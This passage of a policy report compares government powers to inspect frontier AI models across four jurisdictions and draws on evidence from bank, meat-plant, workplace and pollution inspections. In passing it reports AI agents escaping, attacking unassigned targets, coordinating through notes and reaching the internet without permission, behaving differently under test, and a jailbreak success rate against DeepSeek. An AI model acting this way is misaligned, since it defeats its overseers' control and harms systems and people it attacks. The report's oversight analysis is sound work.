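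Lawmakers could make the duties apply whether or not a model is sold by tying them to the computing power used in training or to what the model can do. Such a rule would cover many experiments that never become dangerous, so the duties for models used only internally would have to be light at first. Developers would tell the regulator that the model exists, keep secure records of what it does and report any escape within a day or two.

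## Can a government act on what its inspectors find?

Depending mostly on the country, a government may be able to order a developer to change a model or restrict who gets it after a bad test result, or it may only be able to ask. But legal power doesn't help if officials don't use it. American bank supervisors and meat inspectors had both the findings and the means to act before two disasters in 2023 and 2024.

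### Powers in four jurisdictions

| | Can officials demand access? | Can they block a launch? | What can they do after launch? |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | No, access is voluntary | Not through inspection, but export controls can keep foreigners from using a model | Impose export controls, warn defenders |
| European Union | Yes, for general-purpose models on its market | No, there is no approval stage | Order repairs, restrict or withdraw the model, fine the company |
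| United Kingdom | No, access is voluntary | No | Publish results, warn defenders |
| China | Yes, for services offered to the public | Yes, the service must complete a filing first | Order changes, suspend the service |

American officials who find a dangerous model under Executive Order 14409 can ask its developer to wait. Their strongest legal tool is export control, which the Commerce Department used against Anthropic's Fable 5, but it is poorly suited to this purpose. Export controls keep technology away from foreigners. Anthropic could not check its users' nationality, but a company that could would be free to keep selling a dangerous model to Americans. Export rules have also long exempted published software and technology, so they may not cover open-weight models.

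The European Commission has had much broader powers since 2 August 2026. Under the AI Act, it can demand documents from the developer of a general-purpose model, test the model or appoint experts to test it, and ask for access to the source code. If an evaluation raises serious and well-founded concern about a systemic risk, the Commission can require the developer to reduce the risk. It can also restrict the model's sale in Europe or have the model withdrawn. A developer that refuses access or ignores an order faces a fine of up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

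A fine of three percent of a year's turnover equals about 11 days of sales, so withdrawing from the European market could cost a large company far more. But the Commission doesn't approve models before release, so developers can launch them without waiting for an evaluation. Developers must notify the Commission within two weeks of learning that a model will exceed the Act's computing threshold, which can give officials early warning.

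Britain's AI Security Institute has no power to demand access to a model or delay its release. It relies on persuading developers, publishing its findings and the National Cyber Security Centre's warnings to defenders. This has worked when the developer wanted to fix the problem, as OpenAI and Anthropic did with their safeguards, but it would not work against a developer that disagreed.

Most governments are even less equipped to act. Zeng and Ó hÉigeartaigh (2026) reviewed public information on 24 countries up to the end of August for *Frontier AI Safety and Governance*, a report for the Beijing-based World Internet Conference. Most countries were relatively well prepared in institutions and organisation, but weaker in testing, verification and accountability. At most seven (fewer than 30%) had fairly stable arrangements for reducing risks and controlling deployment, and at most seven had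 them for reporting incidents and near misses.

### China's tests before launch

China comes closest to requiring approval. Since August 2023, companies must complete a security assessment and file with the Cyberspace Administration before they offer the public a generative AI service that could influence public opinion. The company tests the service, or pays someone else to, and submits the results. Officials can then test the service themselves.

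A technical standard from February 2024, which later became the basis of a national one, sets out what the company has to check:

- People examine at least 4,000 randomly chosen items of training data, and at least 96% must be acceptable.
- The company writes at least 2,000 test questions covering 31 kinds of risk. It puts at least 1,000 of them to the model, and at least 90% of the answers must be acceptable.
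- Of at least 300 questions that the model should refuse, it must refuse at least 95%.
- Of at least 300 harmless questions on sensitive subjects, it may refuse no more than 5%.

The last rule sensibly limits false alarms, because without it a company could pass by making its model refuse everything. The other limits are lenient for rare but severe dangers. A model can pass even if it gives 100 unacceptable answers to 1,000 questions and answers 15 of the 300 questions it should refuse. The 31 risks mainly concern content, such as political subversion, discrimination, breaches of privacy and violations of commercial rules, so the tests might not measure a model's skill at breaking into a network.

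There is some evidence that the process stops or changes products. By the end of March 2025, 346 services had completed the filing. The authorities don't publish how many failed, but in July 2024 the Financial Times reported that one Hangzhou AI company's model failed the first time for unclear reasons and passed after months of adjustment, according to an employee. The Cyberspace Administration said that in the first phase of a campaign in spring 2025 it acted against more than 3,500 AI products that broke its rules. Many products therefore either never went through the process or broke the rules afterwards.

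None of this shows that the filing catches what this report calls major problems. In September 2025 the US centre, then called CAISI, published tests of downloaded models from DeepSeek, whose chatbot is available to the Chinese public. When testers used a common method of bypassing safeguards, DeepSeek's most secure model complied with 94% of openly malicious requests, compared with 8% for American models. CAISI was not a neutral judge of a Chinese competitor, and a downloaded model lacks the filters around the Chinese service. But the filing covers only the service in China, and people elsewhere can run the model without those filters.

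### The White House accord

In the United States, the newest commitments concern how companies check themselves. Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI signed the one-page White House Accord on Super Intelligence on 29 September 2026. Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026) describes controls during training and deployment, meant partly to stop models from hacking or gaining unintended access to systems, and an internal team that checks whether those controls work. It also describes an external auditor and a board committee.

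The companies met officials on 3 December and agreed on dates. According to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026), each company is to form its internal team, hire its auditor and announce a process for its controls by 31 December. By 31 January 2027 it is to have minimum internal standards in place and "will aim" to have the board committee review its compliance. Auditors will therefore start up to a month before there are minimum standards to audit against. The companies choose and pay these auditors, and the published schedule has no deadline for telling the government about a serious finding.

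Signing was voluntary, and the accord appears to have no legal force. Five days later, Trump announced a Super Intelligence Force led by Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence. El Cronista's *What is Trump's 'Super Intelligence Force'?* notes that nothing released at the time gave the group a role in enforcing the accord. The group is due to report on AI's risks and opportunities within 120 days, around the beginning of February. The accord could still make action easier if an auditor found something alarming, because a board that had received a written warning could not easily claim ignorance later.

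### State laws and bills in Congress

Some states require more of developers than the federal government does. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires large frontier developers to publish a safety framework and follow it. They must report critical safety incidents to the state within 15 days, or within 24 hours if there is imminent danger of death or serious injury. They must also send the state summaries of the catastrophic risks from using models internally, which an inspection before release would miss. Penalties go up to $1 million per violation. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect in January 2027, gives developers 72 hours to report an incident.

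Neither law makes a developer wait for a state inspector's verdict. An earlier California bill, SB 1047, would have required large developers to hire an outside auditor every year from 2026, but Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it in 2024. In December 2025, President Trump ordered the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court.

A bill from Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal, the Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025, would require developers of the most advanced models to take part in a testing programme at the Department of Energy. A developer who released a model without taking part would be fined at least $1 million a day. The bill would guarantee inspectors access to these models, but it sets no standard that a model must meet. Congress would have to decide later whether officials could block a release.

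If the bill doesn't pass before the current Congress ends in January 2027, it will lapse and its sponsors will have to reintroduce it. Rob Wiblin, who hosts the 80,000 Hours podcast, has worked out how many votes AI bills would need in the next Congress. Democrats will have 56 of the 100 senators and at least 250 of the 435 representatives. Overcoming a Senate filibuster takes 60 votes, which he thinks is probably possible for an AI bill. Overriding a presidential veto takes 67 senators and 290 representatives, so 11 Republicans in the Senate and up to 40 in the House would have to vote against Trump. Wiblin considers this very hard at today's level of concern. He sees better chances for incident reporting and whistleblower protection, which may have large majorities in both parties. He also sees a better chance of getting more money for government testers through a budget bill that the president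 can't easily veto.

### A testing centre with $10 million

The American centre, now called CAISSI, has $10 million a year. The Associated Press's *Staff at U.S. Center for AI Safety Are Reporting* (2026) puts this at about one-eighth of its British counterpart's budget. If an employee costs $250,000 a year with overheads, this would pay for 40 people and leave nothing for computing. METR had free use of about $400,000 worth of OpenAI's models to investigate one incident. At that price, CAISSI's budget would cover 25 such investigations and no staff. The centre therefore depends on developers for free access to their models, which makes it harder for the centre to confront them.

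The administration hired a director for CAISSI in April 2026 and fired him within days. His successor resigned after a few months, and the head of NIST, CAISSI's parent institute, now runs both. A centre without a permanent head can still test models, but it has nobody whose main job is to take a bad result to a cabinet secretary and insist on a response.

CAISI has also stopped publishing its evaluations of models, though it still issues guidance on how to test. Without published results, outsiders can't check the centre's judgement or see whether a company ignored it. In August, Congress began asking about the halt. Two former officials, speaking anonymously to protect current staff, told the Associated Press that the White House had recently asked the centre's staff to report informally to one of its offices. The White House did not answer specific questions about the centre.

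Critics fear that political officials could soften a finding to suit the industry or use one against a company they dislike. The administration's public quarrel with Anthropic makes the second fear plausible. Amos Toh, a lawyer at the Brennan Center for Justice, told the Associated Press that treating model safety as a national security matter draws attention away from privacy, civil rights and consumer protection.

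There is also a good case for having the centre close to the White House. This might bring it more prominence and money, and could speed up action. A small office inside the Commerce Department can't order an intelligence agency to share a threat report or a hospital regulator to issue a warning, while the president's staff can get both done in a day.

These advantages require the White House to receive the results quickly, but not to control them. CAISSI could send each report to the White House and to the relevant committees of Congress at the same time, with a classified annex if necessary. Officials could then disagree with a finding but could not change it without Congress knowing.

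### A framework that nobody outside can read

The rules for American testing are also secret. In September, CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* reported that neither the government nor the companies have to publish the results of a review or even say that one took place. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, volunteered that the company had submitted GPT-6 Astra and called the process "productive". In May, before the order, the Commerce Department removed the announcement of its agreements with Google, Microsoft and xAI from its website without explanation, according to Reuters' *Microsoft, Google, xAI security test details deleted from US government website* (2026).

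The Protect Democracy Project, a non-profit organisation, sued four federal bodies on 1 September for the text of the framework, the names of participating companies and the legal authority behind it. The group argues that the executive branch is now choosing which companies may release products and which customers get them, without any law from Congress (Allen, 2026, *Uncovering the Trump administration's secret rules for AI model release*). The government first released 132 pages, which revealed very little, the AI researcher Marcus (2026) wrote in *Secret US AI evaluation framework has been partly revealed*. In September the government reached an agreement with the group about key documents but then declined to produce them, according to The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework*.

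Bot Mutiny's *White House Withholds All 30 Records on Its AI Pre-Release Review Framework* (2026), a post on a little-known blog, summarises the government's refusal letter of 30 October and the attached index of records. The index lists a seven-page framework dated 31 July and a seven-page draft of an executive order, which is the only record the government cites on legal authority. The other 28 records are messages telling AI companies which trusted partners may have a model before release. The earliest is dated 25 June, so officials were already approving partners five weeks before the framework was finished.

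The government argues for withholding everything because disclosure could cause "grave damage to national security" and because the partners' names come from companies' confidential customer lists. Parts of this argument are convincing. If developers knew the test questions, they could train a model to fail them on purpose, or to fail only those. Attackers who knew the threshold and the partners would learn which models are worth stealing and which networks hold them. Companies may also be more candid when they don't expect their weaknesses to appear in the press.

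But these reasons for secrecy apply much more to questions, scores and names than to procedure. Bank supervisors keep a bank's ratings confidential to avoid starting a run, but the law on what they may do about a bad rating is public. The White House could likewise publish how long a review takes, who decides, what happens when a model crosses the threshold and how a company can object. It could also publish a yearly count of reviews and of models changed because of them. An attacker would gain almost nothing from this information, and the public would learn whether findings lead to action.

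### Who checks the NSA's threshold?

Secrecy matters more when one agency has several roles. The NSA develops the tests and the threshold for a covered frontier model together with the Treasury, the Department of War and CISA, and then decides which models cross the threshold after consulting other officials (Lennett, *Trump Signs Previously Shelved AI Executive Order*, 2026). *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (Federation of American Scientists, 2026) objects that the NSA's director both sets the threshold and decides which models cross it, so nobody outside can catch a mistake. This slightly overstates the NSA's control, because it shares the work of setting the threshold, but the other agencies are also part of the government and have less technical knowledge than the NSA.

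The NSA also has an interest in the outcome, because it both protects networks and gathers intelligence, partly by exploiting software flaws. A model that finds such flaws is useful for its intelligence work but threatens the networks it protects. There is no public evidence that this conflict has influenced a decision, but the conflict alone would make an outside check worth having.

The federation proposes that research centres with government contracts, such as MITRE or MIT's Lincoln Laboratory, assess the tests. They already have secure buildings and cleared staff, and they take no money from AI developers. Federal agencies would still make the final decision. A second team could catch technical mistakes, such as a test that is too easy or measures the wrong skill. The centres would be a weaker check on policy, because the Pentagon sponsors the ones the federation names, and the NSA is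 part of the Pentagon. The federation also wants NIST to publish criteria for trusted partners, based on what an organisation does, which would help a hospital left off the list find out why.

### America first, then Britain

In September 2026, the White House's Office of the National Cyber Director asked OpenAI and Anthropic not to give new models to the UK AI Security Institute until American authorities had reviewed them. Politico first reported the request, and a British official confirmed it to Bloomberg, according to Business Standard's *Donald Trump tells OpenAI, Anthropic to withhold models from UK agency*. A senior American official called this the policy for "every new frontier model", according to Mint's *White House wants US government review of OpenAI, Anthropic’s new AI models*.

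Anthropic had already withheld Claude Mythos 5.1 from the institute, saying that only a set of American organisations could use it. In *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models*, Kelly (2026) connects the request with the models the two companies launched on 22 September, including Claude Opus 5.5. The institute's director, Henry de Zoete, told a parliamentary committee that the institute still had early access to some of the most capable models and had tested GPT-6 Astra before release. The institute did not lose all access afterwards. On 1 December it published results for GPT-6.2 Astra, two weeks after OpenAI launched the model.

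The American government has a reasonable argument for going first. If a model can find flaws in widely used software, the United States wants to repair its own systems before more people can use the model, and every additional copy or connection gives thieves another chance to steal it. The companies are also American, so an accident abroad would become an American diplomatic problem.

But testing in sequence uses up time that both teams need. If a developer allows 30 days and the American review takes 20, the British team has 10 left. If the developer then launches on schedule, the British team's findings arrive too late to change the release. The loss would be larger in subjects other than hacking, where the NSA's resources don't help and the British institute has eight times CAISSI's budget. The British institute discovered how often Astra attacked targets nobody had given it. Testing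 in parallel, with the British team connecting to a model on secured American computers, would address most of the security concern without the delay.

### Silicon Valley Bank: 31 open findings

Inspectors with a permanent right of entry can still fail to stop a problem they see growing. Silicon Valley Bank, which served technology start-ups, took in deposits quickly and put much of the money into long-term bonds. When interest rates rose in 2022, the bonds lost value. On 9 March 2023, customers withdrew $42 billion, and regulators closed the bank the next morning. Officials first estimated that the failure would cost the deposit insurance fund about $20 billion.

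The Federal Reserve, one of the bank's supervisors, reported in an April 2023 review of its own work that the bank had 31 open supervisory findings when it failed, about three times as many as comparable banks. Supervisors had issued six findings about how it managed the risk of running out of cash in November 2021, 16 months before the run on the bank. In 2022 they lowered their rating of its management and began to draft a memorandum of understanding, an informal agreement on what the bank would improve. More than seven months later, they had not finished the draft.

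The supervisors misjudged part of the danger because they considered the bank's cash position sound until late. But according to the review, they also did too little to make the bank quickly repair the weaknesses they knew about. They spent months gathering more evidence and seeking agreement among themselves. A policy of lighter supervision had made staff feel that they needed a stronger case before acting. Nobody had judged the 31 findings harmless, but there was no deadline for deciding whether to act on them.

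A 1991 law requires bank supervisors to restrict a bank once its capital falls below fixed levels. This automatic trigger was never set off at Silicon Valley Bank, because accounting rules let the bank leave about $15 billion of bond losses out of its capital, so its reported capital stayed above those levels.

A deadline might have done more. If a bank had to stop growing once a serious finding about its cash had been open for 12 months, the findings of November 2021 would have triggered that limit four months before the collapse. The bank already owned the bonds by then, so a limit on growth would not have saved it, but pressure to raise capital while customers were calm might have. Deposits had tripled between the end of 2019 and the end of 2021, so a rule requiring closer supervision as soon as the bank doubled in size would have taken effect in time to prevent many of the bond purchases.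 Frontier models also improve quickly, so an inspector's deadlines have to be short enough to expire before the danger has grown much.

### Boar's Head: 69 violations in a year

In the second case, inspectors had the power to stop production on the spot. An American meat plant can't sell its products without the Agriculture Department's mark of inspection, which the department can withhold. In the year to early August 2024, inspectors recorded 69 violations at the Boar's Head plant in Jarratt, Virginia, including mould, insects, dripping water and old meat residue on equipment. In autumn 2022, a federal review had already described conditions there as an "imminent threat".

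In summer 2024, an outbreak of listeria, a bacterium that can kill elderly people and newborns, was traced to liverwurst from the Boar's Head plant. Ten people died and about 60 were hospitalized. The US Department of Agriculture suspended operations at the plant on 31 July, after the company began recalling its products. In September, Boar's Head closed the plant indefinitely and stopped making liverwurst for good. In 2025 the department lifted the suspension, and the company prepared to reopen the plant.

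Each time inspectors wrote up a violation, the company could clean the area and close the case. A wet ceiling on Monday and mould on Friday were treated as separate minor problems, although together they were evidence that the company could not keep the plant clean. OpenAI's staff made a similar mistake before the attack on Hugging Face by dealing separately with an alarm, an outage and a message board.

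A rule that counts repeated violations could have forced a decision. If ten sanitation violations within 90 days led to suspension, and the plant's violations had come at an even rate, it would have reached the limit in less than two months, well before the first known illness in late May 2024. This estimate favors the rule, because the violations were unevenly spaced and some did not involve sanitation. The rule would also close some plants that would never have made anyone ill. Regulators would have to set the number by comparing many plants, and they could first require a deep cleaning and extra listeria tests, which cost much less than a closure.

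### What a trigger for AI models would need

Inspectors and developers could agree on which results would require action before a test begins, when neither knows which side the result will favor. In a hypothetical example, the developer would release a model only to selected customers if it attacked forbidden targets in more than 5% of runs, until a second test gave a lower figure. The rule would have to specify the test instructions as well as the percentage, because in the British simulation GPT-6 Astra exceeded 5% under the original instructions but fell far below it once testers ruled out internet access more clearly. Otherwise, the developer and the inspectors would argue about the instructions in the last week before launch.

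The rule also needs a default for when officials don't act. At the bank and the meat plant, business continued until an official intervened, so delay favoured the company. If a restriction instead began automatically after, say, five working days, an official who thought it unnecessary would have to lift it and give signed reasons. Lifting it may sometimes be right, but a written decision lets investigators ask later what the official knew, as they could when the aviation regulator let the 737 MAX keep flying after its first crash.

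The government should face deadlines too. The Commerce Department's directive against Fable 5 set no deadline for officials to show evidence or lift the restriction. A restriction could expire after seven days unless officials renew it with a written finding that the developer can answer, in a classified setting if necessary. Officials could then act early on thin evidence with less risk, because a restriction based on a false alarm would expire by itself.

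The European Commission could build rules of this kind into how it uses its existing powers. In Britain and the United States, no law lets the testers impose a default, so developers would have to accept the rules in their access agreements. This is a weakness, because a developer racing its rivals can leave the agreement just when the trigger would apply. If the agreement and its triggers were public, the developer would at least have to leave openly.

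## Do inspections reduce harm in other fields?

Silicon Valley Bank and Boar's Head show that inspectors can fail, but not how many other banks and meat plants would have done worse without inspectors. To find out, researchers have to compare inspected businesses with similar uninspected ones. This is difficult because inspectors often visit a place that has just had an accident. Injuries usually fall after an unusually bad year, so they may fall after an inspection even if it had no effect.

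### Random inspections in California

From 1996 to 2006, California's workplace safety agency, Cal/OSHA, randomly chose some workplaces in dangerous industries for inspection. *Randomized government safety inspections reduce worker injuries with no detectable job loss* (Levine, Toffel and Johnson, 2012) compared 409 of these workplaces with 409 that the agency had not chosen, each in the same industry and region as its inspected counterpart and with about as many employees.

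Inspected firms had an estimated 9.4% fewer injuries and 26% lower injury costs than they would have had without inspection. The 95% confidence intervals are wide, from about 2% to 18% for injuries and from 8% to 51% for costs. In testimony to Congress, Levine (2012) reported signs that the decline lasted at least five years, the longest period the team studied.

Inspections did not noticeably hurt the firms. By 2006, 4.4% of the inspected firms had closed, compared with 5.6% of the others, a difference that could easily be due to chance. But the confidence interval for the effect on sales runs from a fall of 8.4% to a rise of 8.8%, so the study does not rule out moderate harm to some businesses.

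The team took its injury figures from insurance claims because inspectors often make a firm keep better records, which can make injuries seem to rise. In the late 1980s, reported injury rates at very large factories more than doubled after federal officials fined a few of them for poor record-keeping. Reported AI incidents may likewise increase at first when governments start inspecting developers, even if the models are getting safer.

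The Department of Labor rated the study's causal evidence only "moderate", although Levine compared the study to a clinical trial. The researchers did not have the list from which Cal/OSHA had drawn the firms, so they had to choose the control group themselves. Inspectors also had some freedom to skip firms on their list. The two groups had similar injury levels and trends beforehand, which makes other explanations less likely but doesn't rule them out.

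### A larger federal lottery

The federal Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA) later provided a better test. Each year it listed workplaces with high injury rates, and when a local office couldn't visit them all, software picked some at random to inspect. Inspectors arrived unannounced, looked for hazards and usually imposed a fine if they found violations.

Arnold Ventures' *A Randomized Controlled Trial of Workplace Health and Safety Inspections* covers 13,251 workplaces, some of which a lottery selected for OSHA inspection. The selected workplaces had 3% fewer serious injuries than the others over about four years. OSHA inspected only about 80% of the selected workplaces, which implies that an inspection reduced serious injuries by roughly 4%. If inspections had no effect, chance would produce a difference this large about 7% of the time, so the result narrowly missed the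 usual 5% threshold for statistical significance.

*Improving Regulatory Effectiveness through Better Targeting* (Johnson, Levine and Toffel, 2023) reports a larger effect from the same programme, 9% fewer serious injuries over five years. Part of the gap arises because OSHA later inspected 24% of the workplaces that the lottery did not select. A simple correction, dividing the 3% by the difference in inspection rates (80% minus 24%), gives about 5.4%. The longer period and other changes in the analysis may account for the rest. The 4% figure deserves some weight because the researchers registered that analysis in advance.

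Conversable Economist's *Improving Regulatory Targeting* (2024) quotes the team's calculation that each inspection prevented 2.4 injuries, a benefit of about $125,000, or 35 times what the inspection cost OSHA. Even if an inspection prevented only 0.8 injuries, as in the earlier analysis, the benefit would be about 12 times the cost.

One evaluation of the federal programme found no significant effect. In *Evaluation of the Occupational Safety and Health Administration's Site-Specific Targeting Program*, Peto, Hoesly and colleagues (2016) followed 2,520 workplaces randomly assigned a warning letter, a letter and an inspection, or neither. But the study could only rule out inspections reducing the injury rate by more than 40%, and would almost certainly have missed a reduction of 9%. In *Evaluation of OSHA's SST Program Using a Randomized Controlled Trial Design*, Cave, Dieterle and colleagues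 (2017) attribute the trial's lack of statistical power to problems in carrying it out.

*The Effect of Workplace Inspections on Worker Safety* (Li and Singleton, 2017) also finds a benefit, using a different method. It compares workplaces just above and just below the injury rate that put them on OSHA's inspection list, and estimates that an inspection prevented about 1.6 cases per 100 full-time workers. The published version (Li and Singleton, 2019) finds the effect clearest in manufacturing and less evident in health services. This may be because inspectors can spot a missing machine guard more easily than they can predict how a nurse will lift a patient. If so, AI inspectors should find it easier to get a faulty filter repaired than to prevent harm that depends on how customers use a model.

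### Who pays the auditor?

In the Indian state of Gujarat, factories had to hire private auditors to measure their pollution. Because the factories chose and paid the auditors, the auditors had a reason to report low pollution. *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) reports a two-year test of a different arrangement.

The trial covered 473 plants, and 233 of them got the new system. The organisers randomly assigned each of these plants an auditor, whom they paid a flat fee from a central fund. Independent teams made unannounced visits to repeat some of the auditors' measurements. In the second year, auditors also earned bonuses for accuracy.

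Under the old system, auditors often reported emissions just below the limit when the true figure was above it. For particulates, a harmful form of air pollution, they reported violations at only 7% of plants, while the real share was 59%, according to Ethical Systems' *Ameliorating Conflicts of Interest and Corruption in Auditing*. Under the new system, auditors reported much more truthfully and plants cut their pollution. The repeat measurements could not be used to punish a plant, so plants probably polluted less because the auditors' own reports had become more honest. 3ie, an organisation that supports evaluations of this kind, reports that Gujarat's regulator began changing its audit rules in response.

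The trial cannot show which part of the new system mattered most, because the plants got all of it at once. The results are still a reason to worry about the White House accord, under which AI companies choose and pay their own auditors. Companies could instead pay into a common fund, and a public body could assign the auditors.

Random rechecks would need to be more frequent for AI than they were in Gujarat. If each measurement has a 20% chance of being rechecked, an auditor who falsifies ten measurements has an 89% chance of having at least one rechecked. At the same rate, an AI auditor who writes two misleading reports a year would have only a 36% chance of having either rechecked that year. Because there are so few AI companies to audit, a second team could repeat part of every audit.

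### Twice as many inspections, little less pollution

More frequent inspections don't help much if inspectors visit the wrong places. *The Value of Regulatory Discretion* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2018) describes an experiment in which the researchers and an Indian environmental regulator doubled the inspection rate at a randomly chosen group of plants and assigned the extra visits at random. Inspectors cited these plants for violations more than twice as often, but compliance improved only slightly.

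An earlier version of the study by Duflo and colleagues helps explain why. Despite the extra visits, the regulator was no more likely to identify extreme polluters, with emissions five times the limit. It was already concentrating on the plants it expected to be worst. According to the 2018 study, half of the plants got less than one inspection a year, while the dirtiest could expect up to ten. In the team's simulations, inspections chosen by the regulator reduced pollution three times as much as the same number of random ones. The regulator's information was still poor, and better monitoring would have reduced emissions further.

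OSHA had more room to improve how it chose workplaces to inspect. It picked them by their injury rate in a single year, and a high rate in one year may just be bad luck. Johnson and colleagues estimate that the same number of inspections would have prevented 1.9 times as many injuries if OSHA had used a four-year average. Machine-learning methods would have raised this only to 2.1 or 2.2 times.

There are few enough frontier models for AI inspectors to look at all of them, so their main problem is deciding which dangers to spend time on. The Indian trial suggests that they should follow up signs of trouble, such as incidents at other companies. UK AISI did this when it designed its simulation for GPT-6 Astra. Inspectors should also keep some time for random checks, because a model's worst flaw may be in an area that has never caused trouble.

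### Two supervisors for almost 500 institutions

In the early 1980s, regional offices supervised American savings institutions, which took deposits and mainly lent money for homes. The office responsible for Texas and four neighbouring states unintentionally lost most of its inspectors when it moved from Little Rock to Dallas at short notice in September 1983. Of the 48 people in its supervision division, 37 resigned, and only two field supervisors remained for almost 500 institutions.

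Kandrac and Schlusche (2021), in *The Effect of Bank Supervision and Examination on Risk Taking*, used the move to separate the effect of supervisors from that of rules. The same federal rules applied to the institutions they studied in every region, and the office had not moved because of anything the institutions did. The working paper, *The Effect of Bank Supervision on Risk Taking* (2018), gives these results:

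- By the end of 1985, the share of assets in risky property investments had risen about 7 percentage points more than in other regions.
- The institutions grew 15% to 21% faster.
- They reported more capital, but only because they made greater use of accounting devices. Their solid capital fell by about one percentage point of assets.
- The extra risk led to an estimated 24 additional failures, at a cost of $5.4 billion to the deposit insurance fund.

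The oil boom and bust in Texas during these years probably doesn't fully explain the pattern, because the risky investments also increased in Arkansas compared with neighbouring Missouri, and neither state depended much on oil. Commercial banks in the affected region had other supervisors and showed no such change. The increase stopped in 1986, when other regions sent 250 staff to carry out six weeks of inspections.

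The number of extra failures is less certain than the change in lending because Kandrac and Schlusche calculated it from how strongly each kind of risk predicted failure elsewhere. Congress had also just allowed savings institutions into types of lending that were new to most of their managers, so supervisors may have mattered more than they usually do. AI developers are in a similar position because each new model can do things that nobody has much experience controlling. But an AI testing centre without the supervisors' powers may have less influence to lose when its staff leave.

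### Safer cars, the same number of accidents

Inspections can find defects and get them fixed without preventing much harm. In a Norwegian experiment that Stein Fosser published in 1992, inspectors checked 46,000 randomly selected cars every year for three years and another 46,000 once, and left 112,000 uninspected. The inspected cars were in better technical condition afterward, but the three groups had similar accident rates. New Jersey stopped safety inspections of private cars in 2010, and the economists Alex Hoagland and Trevor Woolley later found no significant rise in accidents caused by car failure.

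The likely reason is that drivers' mistakes cause far more accidents than worn brakes do. Many owners also repair dangerous faults without waiting for an inspection. Similarly, the number of flaws repaired in an AI model doesn't measure how much harm was prevented. UK AISI's dozen or more reports to OpenAI led to stronger safeguards, but nobody knows how many attacks those changes stopped, since criminals may have had easier methods.

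### What AI inspection has and lacks

In the inspections that worked, inspectors knew the hazard and could compare what they saw with a written standard. They could come back, and a business that ignored them risked a penalty. Inspectors also had a reasonably reliable way to measure the result.

| Condition | In the successful cases | In AI inspection |
|---|---|---|
| Known hazards | Unsafe machines, smoke, risky loans | Partly. Tests exist for hacking and biological misuse, but methods for loss of control are less settled |
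| Written standards | Safety rules, emission limits, capital rules | Mostly lacking in the United States and Britain. The EU has broad duties, China has numerical limits on content |
| Repeat visits | Inspectors or supervisors could return | Partly. Testers have examined successive models, but in the United States and Britain they need the developer's consent |
| Penalties | Fines, formal orders, closure | In the EU and China, but not for refusing a test in the United States or Britain |
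| Honest measurement | Insurance claims, repeated pollution readings | Largely lacking. Developers hold most records of use, and a model may behave differently in a test |

Governments could supply some of what is missing by passing laws that set standards, give inspectors the right to return, and fine companies that refuse to comply. Knowledge of hazards and reliable measurements depend instead on research.

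AI models also change faster than factories. A machine guard installed after an inspection can protect workers for years, which may be why the benefits in California lasted. A repaired filter protects users only until the developer replaces the model or attackers find a way around it. Inspectors therefore get more lasting results from changes to a company's routines, such as a rule that staff stop a test after an agent escapes, than from repairs to a model.

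### From common injuries to rare disasters

A 9% fall in workplace injuries is weak evidence about whether inspectors can prevent a disaster, partly because common and rare harms often have different causes. Suppose an industry has 100 minor accidents a year that cost $10,000 each, and a 1 in 1,000 chance each year of an explosion that costs $10 billion. The expected annual loss is $1 million from the accidents and $10 million from the explosion. If inspectors prevent 9% of the accidents but don't reduce the risk from the explosion, the total expected loss falls by less than 1%.

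Even within workplace safety, a fall in injuries doesn't necessarily mean a fall in deaths. Medical Xpress (2012) describes a RAND study of a California rule that requires employers to have an injury prevention programme. Injuries fell by 20% at workplaces that inspectors had cited for breaking specific parts of the rule, but RAND found no evidence that the statewide death rate fell after the rule was introduced. Many employers apparently didn't know about the rule or weren't persuaded to comply. Deaths are also much rarer than injuries, so a modest improvement might not have been detectable.

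Nobody could run a trial large enough to show whether inspections reduce AI disasters. If 1% of uninspected models caused a disaster and inspections halved that rate, researchers would need about 4,700 models in each group for an 80% chance of detecting the difference, and there would be about 70 disasters across the two groups. The evidence from savings institutions doesn't show whether inspections prevent rare disasters either, because about 26% of the institutions outside the affected region failed.

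Studies of common harms are more informative about large failures when small and large failures share a cause. OpenAI's agents left each other notes and reached the internet without permission weeks before they attacked Hugging Face. An inspector who had made the company deal with these smaller breaches might have prevented the attack. An inspector would be less likely to prevent a disaster that came without warning from an untested capability.

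A small reduction in risk can be worth paying for. If a $100 billion disaster has a 1% chance of happening each year, the expected annual loss is $1 billion. Reducing that loss by 9% is worth $90 million a year, nine times the annual budget of the American testing centre. But this calculation assumes that inspecting AI models would reduce risk by 9%, and researchers have never measured that effect. Even with that reduction, 91% of the risk would remain, so the calculation supports paying for inspections but not relying on them alone.

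Governments could at least measure whether their inspections strengthen safeguards. Inspectors could list 200 specific dangers, test a model's safeguards against a random 100 of them, and let the developer fix the weaknesses they find. A second team would then test all 200 without knowing which ones the inspectors tested. If this team got past the safeguards for 30 of the untested dangers but only 15 of the tested ones, the inspection would have halved the number of weaknesses, and a gap that large would be unlikely to arise by chance. The comparison would understate the benefit if a fix for one danger also protected against others, and it wouldn't cover dangers missing from the list.

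## What gets past the approval of drugs and aircraft?

Workplace inspectors visit businesses that are already running. Drug and aircraft regulators have more power, because a company can't sell a new medicine or airliner until the regulator approves it. Supporters of licences for AI often cite these two systems as examples to follow. Both have kept dangerous products off the market, but they have also approved some that later killed people.

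### How many patients try a drug before approval

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) decides whether a company may sell a new drug. The company first tests the drug in laboratories and on animals, then on people in three phases. The early phases are small, so a drug that turns out to be dangerous harms few people.

| Phase | Typical number of participants | Main purpose | Side effect rate still possible after no cases in the largest group |
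|---|---:|---|---:|
| 1 | 20 to 100 | Find a safe dose | 3 in 100 |
| 2 | Up to several hundred | See whether the drug seems to work | About 1 in 100 |
| 3 | 300 to 3,000 | Compare it with another treatment or a placebo | 1 in 1,000 |

The last column applies the rule of three. In phase 3, researchers usually choose at random which patients get the new drug, so that they can separate its effects from those of the illness. Since the other patients don't get it, fewer than 3,000 people may take the drug.

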